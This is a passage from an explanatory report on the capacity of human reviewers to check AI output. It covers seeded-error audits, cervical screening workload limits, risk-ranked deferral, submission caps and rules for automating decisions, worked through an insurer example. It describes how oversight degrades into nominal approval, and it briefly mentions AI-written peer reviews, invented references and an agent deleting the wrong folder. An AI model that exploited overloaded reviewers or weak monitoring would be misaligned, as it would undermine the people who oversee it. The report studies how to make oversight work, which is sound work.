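Naito also ran 100,000 simulations in which volume grew by 10 to 27% a year and the time per item by 10 to 40%. When adding reviewers was the only remedy, load typically exceeded capacity in year five. But Naito chose those ranges, and there is no direct evidence that the time per item is growing.

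### Rising volume in journals, patents and code

The evidence that volume is growing is much better. Naito cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Authors who started using language models increased their output by 24 to 89%, depending on their field and background. These are one-time increases, so they don't give an annual growth rate. For that, Naito cites mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv, which were 33.5% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Preprints don't get full peer review, but many later go to journals, which have to find reviewers.

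Peer reviewers show signs of struggling. An estimated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. At two other computer science conferences in 2025, about one in twenty accepted papers contained at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers missed these references, but this doesn't prove that the reviewers were overloaded, since checking references has never been a large part of peer review.

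Patent offices may face the same problem. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month doesn't establish a trend, but it shows how suddenly the workload can rise while the number of trained examiners stays the same.

In programming, the reviewer's own tools generate the requests to review. A developer whose coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day would need 100 minutes to give each request 30 seconds. Rules that let some commands run without approval, and Claude Code's auto mode, both reduce the number of requests, but neither ensures that the developer checks the remaining ones well.

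### Items, minutes and effort

An organisation can measure its review capacity in several ways. Items per hour is the easiest to count, but it favours reviewers who read the least. Unless items are weighted by difficulty, it is also unfair to reviewers who get the disputed claims.

Time per item is more useful, because a very short time is good evidence of a poor check. A reviewer who approves a disputed claim in 20 seconds can't have read the policy and looked at the photographs. A long time is weak evidence of a good check, because the log records only how long a draft was open on the screen, and the reviewer may have spent part of that time on the telephone. The insurer should also record which documents reviewers open.

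Neither figure measures how hard the work is. For that, researchers still widely use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of items, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it.

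An insurance reviewer might answer like this after a morning at 86 seconds a draft:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Poor performance | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1,120, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 75. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a simple average, which here is 60. The separate ratings are often more helpful than the overall score. A high score for time pressure suggests that the company should reduce the load, while high frustration with little time pressure may mean that the screen is bad or the rules are unclear.

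The index has no fixed score above which work becomes unsafe, so it is best for comparing two ways of organising the same job. It also can't replace a measure of accuracy, since people can feel comfortable while missing errors. For example, most of the doctors who overlooked mistakes in AI-drafted messages thought the drafts were safe.

### Later reversals and seeded errors

Some wrong decisions are reversed when a customer appeals or an auditor reopens the file. These reversals involve real mistakes that did harm, but they come late and reveal only some of the errors. Customers rarely complain when an insurer pays them too much, and many accept a wrongful refusal. The insurer currently misses about 13 errors a day. If half are wrongful refusals and one in five of those customers appeals, the company will hear about one or two of the 13. A rise in reversals could mean that review has become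 worse, or only that appealing has become easier.

Seeded errors give a catch rate much sooner, because the organisation planted the mistakes and knows which items are wrong.

Airports test X-ray screeners with "threat image projection" software, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the bag see a message that the threat was not real, and those who let it through see a message that they missed it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could never estimate a catch rate from them. The projected images also give screeners regular practice and immediate feedback, which their ordinary work rarely provides.

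The insurer could hide 20 seeded errors a day among its 1,000 drafts. Reviewers would need an hour a day to check those 20 properly. They now have time to check only 47% of the drafts and catch 70% of the errors in those, so they would catch about 33% of the seeded errors. A rate this low would show that reviewers were overloaded even if they did each check carefully.

After 20 working days the company would have results for 400 seeds, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. For one reviewer, with 100 seeds, the margin is about 9 points, so the results are better suited to planning than to judging individuals.

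Seeds can give a misleading result if they are easier or harder to spot than the AI's real mistakes, so the insurer should copy errors that the AI has made before. Adding 20 seeds almost doubles the share of wrong drafts, from 2% to 3.9%. People notice errors more often when errors are common, so the test may overstate how well reviewers caught them before seeding began. If the insurer keeps seeding, reviewers may also catch more of the real errors. The insurer must remove every seeded draft before the decision reaches a customer.

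Seeds measure only misses. To estimate false alarms, someone has to recheck a sample of the drafts that reviewers flagged.

Naito proposes combining these measures to find an organisation's capacity. The organisation would compare each day's workload with its missed errors, wrong approvals and later reversals, and set the limit below the level where these start to rise. It would then use seeded errors to check that performance doesn't decline. But busy days may also bring harder items. After a storm, for example, the insurer may get more claims and more fraud. It would learn more by deliberately varying the workload while keeping the mix of claims the same.

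### Why approval rates and throughput mislead

Many managers already have figures for how many items reviewers finish and how many they approve. Both can improve while review gets worse. The insurer would see the following if it compared proper review of every draft with its present arrangement:

| | All 1,000 checked | 480 checked, 520 signed unread |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 50 | 24 |
| Decisions signed per hour | 20 | 42 |
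| Drafts approved | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Errors caught | 14 | 6.7 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 13.3 |

Misses have more than doubled under the present arrangement, but only the last row shows this, and the company can't see that row without seeded errors or a second review. From the other rows, the arrangement looks more than twice as productive, and the AI seems more reliable because reviewers approve more of its drafts and find fewer errors.

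As Naito points out, an institution can respond only to the errors it detects. If reviewers have less time, they detect fewer errors, and managers may conclude that the AI has improved and give the reviewers even more to do.

### The 100-slide limit in cervical screening

For decades, US laboratories have limited and weighted the work of people who screen Pap tests. In a Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the cervix, and a trained screener called a cytotechnologist examines them on a slide for cancer or changes that may lead to it. Most slides are normal, so the job has much in common with checking AI output.

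In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed "Pap mills", laboratories that gave screeners an incentive to rush. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the following year, and the federal workload limit is central to the rules under it. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that before the limit, some screeners were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that the numbers in the new limit had no scientific backing.

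The current rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, set an absolute maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. That allows an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine up to 50. The rules also prohibit laboratories from using the maximum as a performance target.

A supervisor must also set an individual workload limit for each screener, based on the screener's results, and reassess it at least every six months. Part of the evidence comes from a second review of 10% of the cases the screener judged negative, done before patients get their results. The laboratory must also compare serious findings with later tissue samples. If a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years.

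Laboratories have been less careful in practice. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, estimated in 2010 that 95 to 99% of screeners had an individual limit equal to the legal maximum. Bredt had never inspected a laboratory that had noticed its own violations. When inspectors find a violation, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide the screener examined that day.

### Counting slides that a machine has sorted

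In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an imaging system that selects 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to look at. If they all look normal, the screener can report a negative result without examining the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the screener has to review the whole slide. The FDA set a maximum of 200 slides a day for this system, and 170 for a competing one in 2008 (Gagnon, 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*).

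The trial behind the higher limit had only eight screeners, and some of its daily totals were projections. One screener's average of 230 slides a day was scaled up from 4.5 hours of work to eight hours, although no one had shown that a person could keep up that pace all day.

Laboratories also disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. In 2010 the FDA settled the question with weights, which Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, translates into minutes:

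| Type of review | Weight | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Whole slide only | 1 | 4.8 |
| Selected areas, then whole slide | 1.5 | 7.2 |

The weighted total may not exceed 100. Suppose a screener examines 100 slides, looking only at the selected areas of 80 and at both the selected areas and the full slide for the other 20. The total is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.5, or 70. With the same mix, the law would allow 142 slides a day.

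The accuracy of a weight depends on the review times used to set it. Gutierrez reports that a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study timed 102 screeners and found a median of about 4.8 minutes for a whole slide. Half of the reviews took longer than that. If the FDA based the weight on the time within which three-quarters of reviews were finished, the maximum might have to fall below 100.

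Gutierrez also suggests individual weights that the imaging system would update from each screener's recent work. This would suit people who work at different speeds. But if the update depended only on speed, screeners who rushed would get lower weights and could then examine even more slides, so it would also have to consider accuracy.

### What happened when screeners sped up

The laboratory figures that Trueblood and colleagues cite come from *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010), a study of three screeners in Indianapolis who used the imaging system. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15% more, but told them this was not a quota. The screeners examined 9,667 slides over the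 eight weeks, and colleagues rescreened every one.

| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides reviewed in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides judged abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False negatives | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in false negatives is based on 11 missed cases at the usual pace and 21 at the fastest. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8 times in 100, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Rescreening finds only about 30% of misses, so Elsheikh and colleagues triple the counts and argue that the difference then becomes significant. But the added cases are estimates, so tripling the counts adds no new evidence.

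The fall in abnormal findings is stronger evidence. Some of the published totals for the last phase are inconsistent, but the three screeners' individual results still show a fall from 10.4% to 8.6%. Chance alone would produce a fall this large less than one time in fifty.

The screeners seem to have raised their threshold for calling a slide abnormal. In interviews, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to review the whole slide. They flagged fewer slides, and among those they judged mildly atypical, the share with high-risk HPV, the group of viruses that causes most cervical cancer, rose from 47.6% to 58.6%. A manager who looked only at the share of flags that were correct would have thought their work had improved.

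The reviewers turned the researchers' target into a quota for themselves, and two of them used a timer to keep pace. They stopped discussing difficult cases because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less of the patients, became unfriendly to colleagues and said they couldn't work like this permanently. A questionnaire about effort would probably have given a warning well before anyone counted the misses.

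The study involved only three people in one laboratory, and the fastest phase always came last, so tiredness from the earlier weeks may have contributed to the results. The screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful. However, Elsheikh (2015) reports that a second study of three screeners using the competing system had similar results.

How well a machine compares with manual reviewers also depends on how much time those reviewers have. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compares three large trials. Screening with a machine found 0.81 times as many abnormalities as manual screeners who worked for less than six hours a day, examined no more than 50 slides and spent at least six minutes on each. It found 1.07 times as many as manual screeners without these restrictions. A company that compares its AI with overworked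 staff may therefore credit the AI with an improvement that giving them more time would also have achieved.

### Professional limits and current AI systems

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using these machines average no more than 70 weighted slides per screener a day. It also recommended at most seven hours of screening, with breaks, and a full review of at least 15% of slides, so that screeners couldn't speed up by skipping full reviews. The 70 is a laboratory average, not a maximum for each person, because screeners and slides vary. Some countries are stricter than the US. PathologyOutlines gives daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK, though differences in method make them hard to compare directly.

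The same weights now apply to AI-assisted review. Hologic announced US clearance of its Genius system in February 2024, according to MLO's *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system* (2024). The system scans the slide and shows the screener a gallery of the most suspicious cells. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each AI-assisted review as half a slide, so a screener may do up to 200 a day.

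In the trial, reviewers using Genius missed 18.5% of the most serious abnormalities, compared with 26% for those who examined whole slides by hand. Among 12 screeners, the FDA found almost no relationship between how long they took and how many abnormalities they caught. The fastest, with a median of 46 seconds, caught 92.3% and wrongly flagged 6.2% of normal cases. The slowest took 148 seconds, caught 98.0% and wrongly flagged 27.4%. The fastest was slightly better at telling normal from abnormal as measured by d′, from signal detection theory, scoring about 3.0 against 2.7.

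This is compatible with the Indianapolis study, because the FDA compared different people at speeds they had chosen, and a skilled person may be both fast and accurate. Elsheikh and colleagues compared the same people before and after they sped up, which is the comparison an employer needs when it plans to raise a quota. The 12 screeners weren't working on the trial full time, so their results can't show how accurate they would be after 200 cases in a day. More than a third of the cases were abnormal, several times the usual share, which probably helped the screeners stay alert.

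New York has had a stricter limit than the federal one, at 80 Pap slides a day, or up to 96 for an accurate, experienced screener with special approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), a set of proposals from August, would raise the limit to 100 and abolish the special approvals. Screeners would still have individual limits and regular assessments. The state accepted comments until 4 September, according to the Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards*.

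Converting all these limits to weighted slides per hour makes it possible to compare them with the pace in Indianapolis:

| | Weighted slides per hour |
|---|---|
| Indianapolis screeners, usual pace | 9.1 |
| Professional recommendation, 70 in seven hours | 10 |
| New York's standard limit before the proposed change | 10 |
| Indianapolis screeners, fastest pace | 11.4 |
| Federal maximum and New York's proposal | 12.5 |

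The Indianapolis screeners found fewer abnormalities at 11.4 slides an hour and said they couldn't sustain that pace. New York's standard limit prohibits it, but the federal maximum allows it, and the state's proposed limit would too.

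## Designing review work that people can do

The federal limit on cervical slides stops a laboratory from giving one person too many, but the laboratory still has to find someone to look at the rest. The insurer has the same problem, and if it can't go from four reviewers to the 11 it needs, it has to change what they review or how.

### Choosing which cases people see

The insurer's reviewers now check 480 drafts properly, and which ones they check is a matter of chance. Those drafts contain 48% of the errors, and the reviewers catch 70% of those, or 6.7 out of 20. If software could rank the drafts by risk so that the first 480 contained 80% of the errors, or 16, the same reviewers would catch 11.2 at the same 70% rate.

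They could instead skim all 1,000 drafts at 86 seconds each. Skimming would be better only if it caught more than 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the errors. The required rate depends on how good the ranking is:

| Share of all errors in the 480 drafts | Errors caught by careful checks | Catch rate at which skimming does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (no better than chance) | 6.7 | 34% |
| 60% | 8.4 | 42% |
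| 80% | 11.2 | 56% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 66.5% |

The riskiest drafts are probably also the slowest to check. If disputed claims take 14 minutes each and ordinary ones take five, reviewers can check all 50 disputed claims and 148 ordinary ones in 24 hours of work. That is 198 checks instead of 480, so the ranking would have to be much better for those checks to cover 80% of the errors.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) ranks cases by the expected saving from review. This is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the cost of the error, minus the cost of review, including the reviewer's own mistakes. An organisation using this rule reviews cases in descending order of expected saving until it reaches the number it has time for or the saving falls to zero.

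Leaving false alarms aside, checking a draft with a 4% chance of a 100-dollar error prevents 2.80 dollars of harm on average. Checking a draft with a 2% chance of a 450-dollar error prevents 6.30 dollars, so that draft should come first even though it is less likely to be wrong. Because the insurer budgets in hours, it should also favour drafts that are quick to check.

The same paper proves that handing cases to people raises accuracy only if they are right about those cases more often than the AI. The insurer's review could easily fail to meet this condition. If a reviewer's flag automatically reversed the AI's decision, a full review of 1,000 drafts would correct 14 errors and create 49 new ones, leaving 55 wrong decisions instead of 20. At these error rates, review would raise accuracy only for drafts with more than a one in 15 chance of being wrong. The insurer therefore needs someone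 to recheck the flags.

Reviewers also differ in which cases they judge well. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns cases to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. Without the capacity limits, it could send every case to the best reviewer. In fraud detection tests, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but the nine fraud analysts were simulated.

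Ranking drafts by the AI's uncertainty puts its high-confidence mistakes at the bottom of the list, where nobody checks them. The insurer should therefore use some of its checks on randomly chosen drafts. If it used 48 of its 480 daily checks this way, it would review 960 random drafts in 20 working days, but 48 fewer risky drafts each day.

### Choosing which questions people answer

An organisation can also ask a person about only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI model scored every aspect, and a statistical rule chose which ones to ask a person about. The aim was to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that reviewers had given each of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR in 2019 and 2021.

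GPT-5-mini was a poor reviewer by itself. Its overall scores were wrong by 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A model fitted to its separate scores on ten aspects was wrong by about 0.70. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the average error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten.

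In its simplest form, the rule is:

value of asking = (weight of the human answer)² × (variation in human answers that the AI can't predict)

The weight measures how strongly the unpredictable part of the human answer affects the final score. Asking a person adds little if the AI always gives two points too many, because subtracting two corrects that bias. It adds much more if the AI gives nearly every paper the same score. This is why the rule worked better than choosing the aspects on which people and the AI seemed likely to disagree most.

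With a limit of three questions, the rule selected the same three for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was and how much it mattered. A fixed list of those three did just as well. The rule never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews mentioned it and the human answers hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation name such subjects in advance and always have a person assess them, which adds one question here.

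In the experiment, an AI model extracted the human judgements from old reviews. The reviewers had read the whole paper, and their scores were part of the average that the method tried to predict. A stricter test used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects then gave 89 to 94% of the improvement that all ten gave, down from 94 to 98%. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved, since someone who judges three aspects still has to read the paper. Asking only about the photographs would save the insurer time if reviewers could answer without opening the rest of the file.

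Better evidence on the screen can also shorten a check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for court staff who review lawsuits in which the defendant never responded. The tool recommends a finding on each legal requirement and cites the passages and tables in the case file that support it. In a simulated court, it raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%. If the insurer's checks took 2.25 minutes instead of three, four reviewers could do 640 a day. But they might read only what the AI cited, so the insurer should include seeded errors that reviewers can catch only by reading other parts of the file.

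### Making fewer, larger decisions

One check can sometimes settle many cases. After a storm, 300 claims may depend on whether the power failed in one district and how the policy defines "storm". Checking the 300 drafts separately would take 15 hours. A reviewer could instead spend an hour on those two questions, and ordinary software could compare each payment with the policy's limits.

A person using a coding agent can similarly approve the plan and inspect the finished work, while an automated check handles the commands in between. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts, which may mean they give plans more thought.

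When one decision covers many customers, a mistake in it can affect all of them. If one reviewer has a 30% chance of overlooking a wrong definition of "storm", there is a 30% chance that all 300 customers get a decision based on it. If four reviewers worked through the drafts separately and their misses were independent, the chance that all four overlooked it would be below 1%, and anyone who noticed could warn the others. The insurer should therefore have at least two people check a decision that covers hundreds of customers.

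Reviewers who see only the larger decision miss details. An agent can delete the wrong folder while carrying out a sensible plan to tidy up a project, and a reviewer who never opens individual claims won't notice that a dozen of them contain the same photograph. That reviewer may also lose the skill to judge a disputed claim.

However, some problems are visible only across many outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns over days or weeks and has the system changed. A reviewer could approve 50 refusals without seeing that nearly all came from one region. The insurer should give someone time to look for such patterns, and could use an hour saved on routine drafts.

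### Limiting how much comes in

Patent offices and journals can't control how much people send them, but they can limit how much they accept for review at once. Naito proposes doing this without judging the quality of submissions, because that would either take reviewers' time or depend on another fallible AI.

The proposal starts with a load score, which counts features such as pages, patent claims and references. Each count is divided by the median for earlier submissions in the same field to give x, and each feature has a weight w:

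score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

If every weight is 1, a patent application with twice the usual number of claims, twice the usual pages and few references scores 2 × 2 × 1, or 4. No factor can be less than 1, so the short reference list doesn't offset the extra pages.

The second part is a cap on review time, for example 100 hours a week for all examiners together. Unfinished work waits until the following week. The cap protects reviewers even if the score is inaccurate, but the queue of applicants can still grow.

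Finally, people who exceed their allowance or send unusually heavy submissions have to use a separate pathway. This pathway must not use reviewers' time or involve judging content, and each extra submission must take some of an identified person's own time. Otherwise, someone with an AI model could send thousands with almost no effort. Naito's example is a wait at an office that checks identity. With a base time of two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait.

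Naito offers this as proof that the requirements are compatible, but doesn't recommend it. The wait would be hardest on people who are disabled, are poor or live far away, while rich applicants could pay others to wait for them. In one of Naito's calculations, a submission is worth about 333 hours of a stand-in's wages, so no reasonable wait would deter it. Charging a fee instead would favour the rich even more, because they wouldn't need to find anyone to wait for them.

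Another objection is that a long delay can defeat people's right to apply for a patent or go to court. Naito replies that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate processing, and that an applicant who gets only a nominal review has lost the examination anyway. The office could record the legal filing date at once, exempt urgent cases and grant hardship waivers. This is a fair answer for journals but a weaker one for courts, as Naito partly accepts. Even patent offices may struggle to impose limits. The US office adopted a rule in 2007 restricting the number of claims in an application, but withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

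Applicants can also adapt. A limit on submissions gives them a reason to put more into each one, and AI makes it easy to rewrite a text to fit any published score. In Naito's simulations, combining the limit with the score typically delayed overload from year five to year eight. But if applicants learned to evade the score within about six years, the combination delayed overload for longer than hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations. These results depend on growth rates and effects that Naito assumed.

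### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has used a simpler limit of two new papers a month per submitter. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

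Submissions then reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only 1.1%. Submissions might have grown faster without the limit, so one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the limit had an effect.

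The rule limits how many papers each person can upload, so the total can keep growing as more people submit. The Russian news outlet The Insider reports that a paper with several authors counts only against the author who uploads it. Five colleagues taking turns could therefore upload ten papers a month.

The limit might still help moderators. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the limit stops those authors, moderators' workload could fall even as total submissions rise. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so people can't keep submitting until something gets through. To find out whether the limit reduces the workload, arXiv would have to measure moderators' hours as well as submissions.

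The insurer can't tell customers to make fewer claims, because they have paid for cover. It could slow down its AI's drafting, but customers would then wait longer.

### Breaks and rotation

People miss more as a long session goes on, so one remedy is to give them less to do as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes software that counts the cases a person has handled. Early in a session, it sends the person difficult cases. Later, the AI handles even some difficult ones, because a tired person may do worse. The method was more accurate than others that assumed people never tire.

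These tests simulated both the people and their fatigue. In one version, the simulated person starts at 90% accuracy, quickly warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. The model leaves out recovery during a session, so it can't show how long a break should be or how often people need one.

Breaks reduce the time available for checking. If the insurer's reviewers took ten minutes off every hour, they would have 20 hours for review instead of 24 and could check 400 drafts instead of 480. If they chose drafts at random, their catch rate would have to rise from 70% to 84% to catch as many errors as before. If the drafts were ranked well by risk, the reviewers would skip only the 80 least risky, and a smaller improvement would be enough.

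Rotation costs the company less, because reviewers can spend those ten minutes on other useful work, such as calling customers or explaining their rejections to the people who maintain the AI. The insurer could test rotation by giving it to half the team for a month, swapping the groups, and comparing how many seeded errors reviewers caught with and without it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

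If reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's answer, that first decision can't depend on it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. With these methods, people followed wrong advice less often than when the AI only explained its recommendation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers may resist them.

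Even people who form their own view may combine it badly with the AI's. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, but radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. Those with access gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both often came from the same information.

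Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could help more if it used information the radiologist didn't have. The insurer's AI, for example, could examine power company records while the reviewer reads the customer's file. Another option is to stop asking one person to combine the AI's answer with their own. The reviewer decides without seeing the AI's draft, and if the two agree, the decision goes out. If they differ, the case goes to a second reviewer.

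Deciding a claim from scratch takes longer than checking a draft. If each claim took six minutes, the four reviewers could handle only 240 a day. The insurer could have them decide a sample of 20 this way, which would take two hours of reviewer time. This would also give them regular practice without AI, as Wharton Human AI Research recommends.

### A second reviewer

Having a second reviewer check a draft takes time that could be spent on the first check of another. Suppose the 480 riskiest drafts contain 16 errors, with ten in the riskiest 160 and two in the least risky 160. If reviewers check each draft once, they catch 11.2 errors on average, or 70%.

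They could instead skip the last 160 and use that time to check the first 160 again. If the second reviewer's misses are independent, the total rises to 11.9. At the level of dependence that nuclear analysts call high, it is only 10.9, so the insurer would have done better with single checks. This is another reason to keep the second reviewer's work separate from the first's. Reserving second reviews for the riskiest cases, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did with images that scored 10, also helps.

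### Paying people to check

When AI is rarely wrong, a bonus for correct decisions mostly rewards people for the AI's accuracy. A company could instead pay for independent work, but the details matter a great deal. In the experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off*, 180 people had five minutes to identify up to 30 blurred images with advice from an AI. The most anyone could earn in bonuses was £1.80 in all three groups:

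| Payment for each correct answer | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|
| 6p, however reached | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p if the person solved it without accepting the advice | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it when the AI was unsure | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus for solving any image independently made accuracy slightly worse, because some people put earning it ahead of getting the answer right. The targeted bonus improved accuracy by only one percentage point. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with ordinary pay. A company might prefer ordinary pay if it has a backlog to clear, or the targeted bonus if it is more worried about serious errors.

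The insurer could also pay the bonus that Yin and colleagues propose for catching seeded errors. If 2% of its drafts contain a seeded error, and checks still cost 1.50 dollars and catch 70% of errors, checking pays if the bonus for each catch is at least 1.50 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about 107 dollars. The accuracy bonus would have to be just as large, but the company pays the seeded-error bonus only when a reviewer catches a seed, so it costs an average of 1.50 dollars a draft, compared with more than 100 for the accuracy bonus.

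The scheme depends on reviewers not recognising the seeds. Yin and colleagues suggest creating them by altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes are realistic, but the supply is limited. The bonus must also require reviewers to correct the draft, or they could collect it by flagging everything. Overloaded reviewers might also hunt for seeds and neglect the customer.

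### Authority to stop or slow the system

Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The drone experiment suggested that a useless button can make this illusion worse.

A reviewer who finds that the AI is using the wrong definition of "storm" should be able to hold every draft that depends on that definition until someone corrects it, rather than only reject one draft. Holding only the affected drafts avoids delaying hundreds of sound ones. The company shouldn't penalise her if she had good reasons for the hold but turns out to be wrong.

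The reviewer also needs enough time to check each draft properly. The software could give her the next draft only when she has finished the last, and keep unchecked drafts from going out. About 520 customers a day would then wait, and managers, seeing a queue instead of signed approvals, would be tempted to tell reviewers to hurry. To prevent this, the company should decide beforehand what to do when the queue reaches a day's work, such as bringing in more reviewers or openly releasing low-risk claims without review.

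*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an automatic response of this kind for AI agents. Software decides when an agent must refer an action to a person, and carries out only the exact action the person approved. If referrals become too frequent, the system either narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing what the agent may do reduces referrals if the agent then attempts less, but requiring a second approver doubles the review work when people are already overloaded.

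The proposal also records each approval under a person's name so that careless approvals can be traced. If reviewers didn't have enough time for each decision, that record would mainly show whom to blame. The paper accepts that its design can't ensure that people think carefully about what they approve.

### When to remove the human check

Moehring suggests that automating decisions where an AI is highly confident, and moving people to harder cases, may work better than having them nominally review everything. But an AI can be confident and wrong, so an organisation needs separate evidence of its accuracy before it stops reviewing those decisions.

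Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, treats automation as a permission that needs fresh evidence. People audit a random sample of the decisions in each risk group. The organisation may automate a group only if:

upper estimate of the error rate + allowance for change since the audits ≤ limit

Everything else stays with people. The allowance is necessary because the results of recent decisions often arrive late. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast the error rate can change, no number of old audits can guarantee the current rate, because the same records could exist whether today's automated decisions were all correct or all wrong.

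Suppose the insurer wants to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of a group of simple claims are wrong. For a single test, Deng's formula requires 299 random audits with no errors, or about 570 with one error. If the audits were four weeks old on average and the error rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, the audits would have to show that the rate was 0.6% or less when they were done, which takes 498 audits with no errors. Deng's full method requires more audits because it allows for repeated tests.

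Audits use the same people whose time automation is meant to save. Deng tested the method on three sets of financial data with simulated audits, assuming that error rates didn't change:

| Data | Decisions automated | Decisions left to people | Audits of automated decisions | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 84.4% | 15.6% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | 67.4% | 32.6% | 13.4% | 46.0% |
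| Elliptic++ | 81.3% | 18.7% | 24.4% | 43.1% |

In the last case, people did more reviews for audits than for the decisions left to them. An organisation has to look for a level of auditing that is high enough to avoid delaying automation but not so high that it cancels the saving.

The insurer could apply this to 700 simple claims a day that the AI proposes to pay in full. Suppose audits show that 0.4% of them, or 2.8 a day, are wrong. Reviewers would spend 32.5 hours a day checking the other 300 drafts and about an hour auditing 35 of the 700. They would miss 5.2 errors in the drafts they checked, so about eight errors a day would get through in total, compared with 13.3 now and six if people checked everything. To have some slack, the company would need seven reviewers instead of 11, though four would still be too few.

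The insurer would bear most of the cost of mistakes in these payments, since customers rarely suffer from being paid too much. But a mistaken refusal leaves a customer without money they are owed. For this kind of reason, Deng allows separate limits for automatic approval and automatic blocking, and the insurer could still have a person review every refusal.

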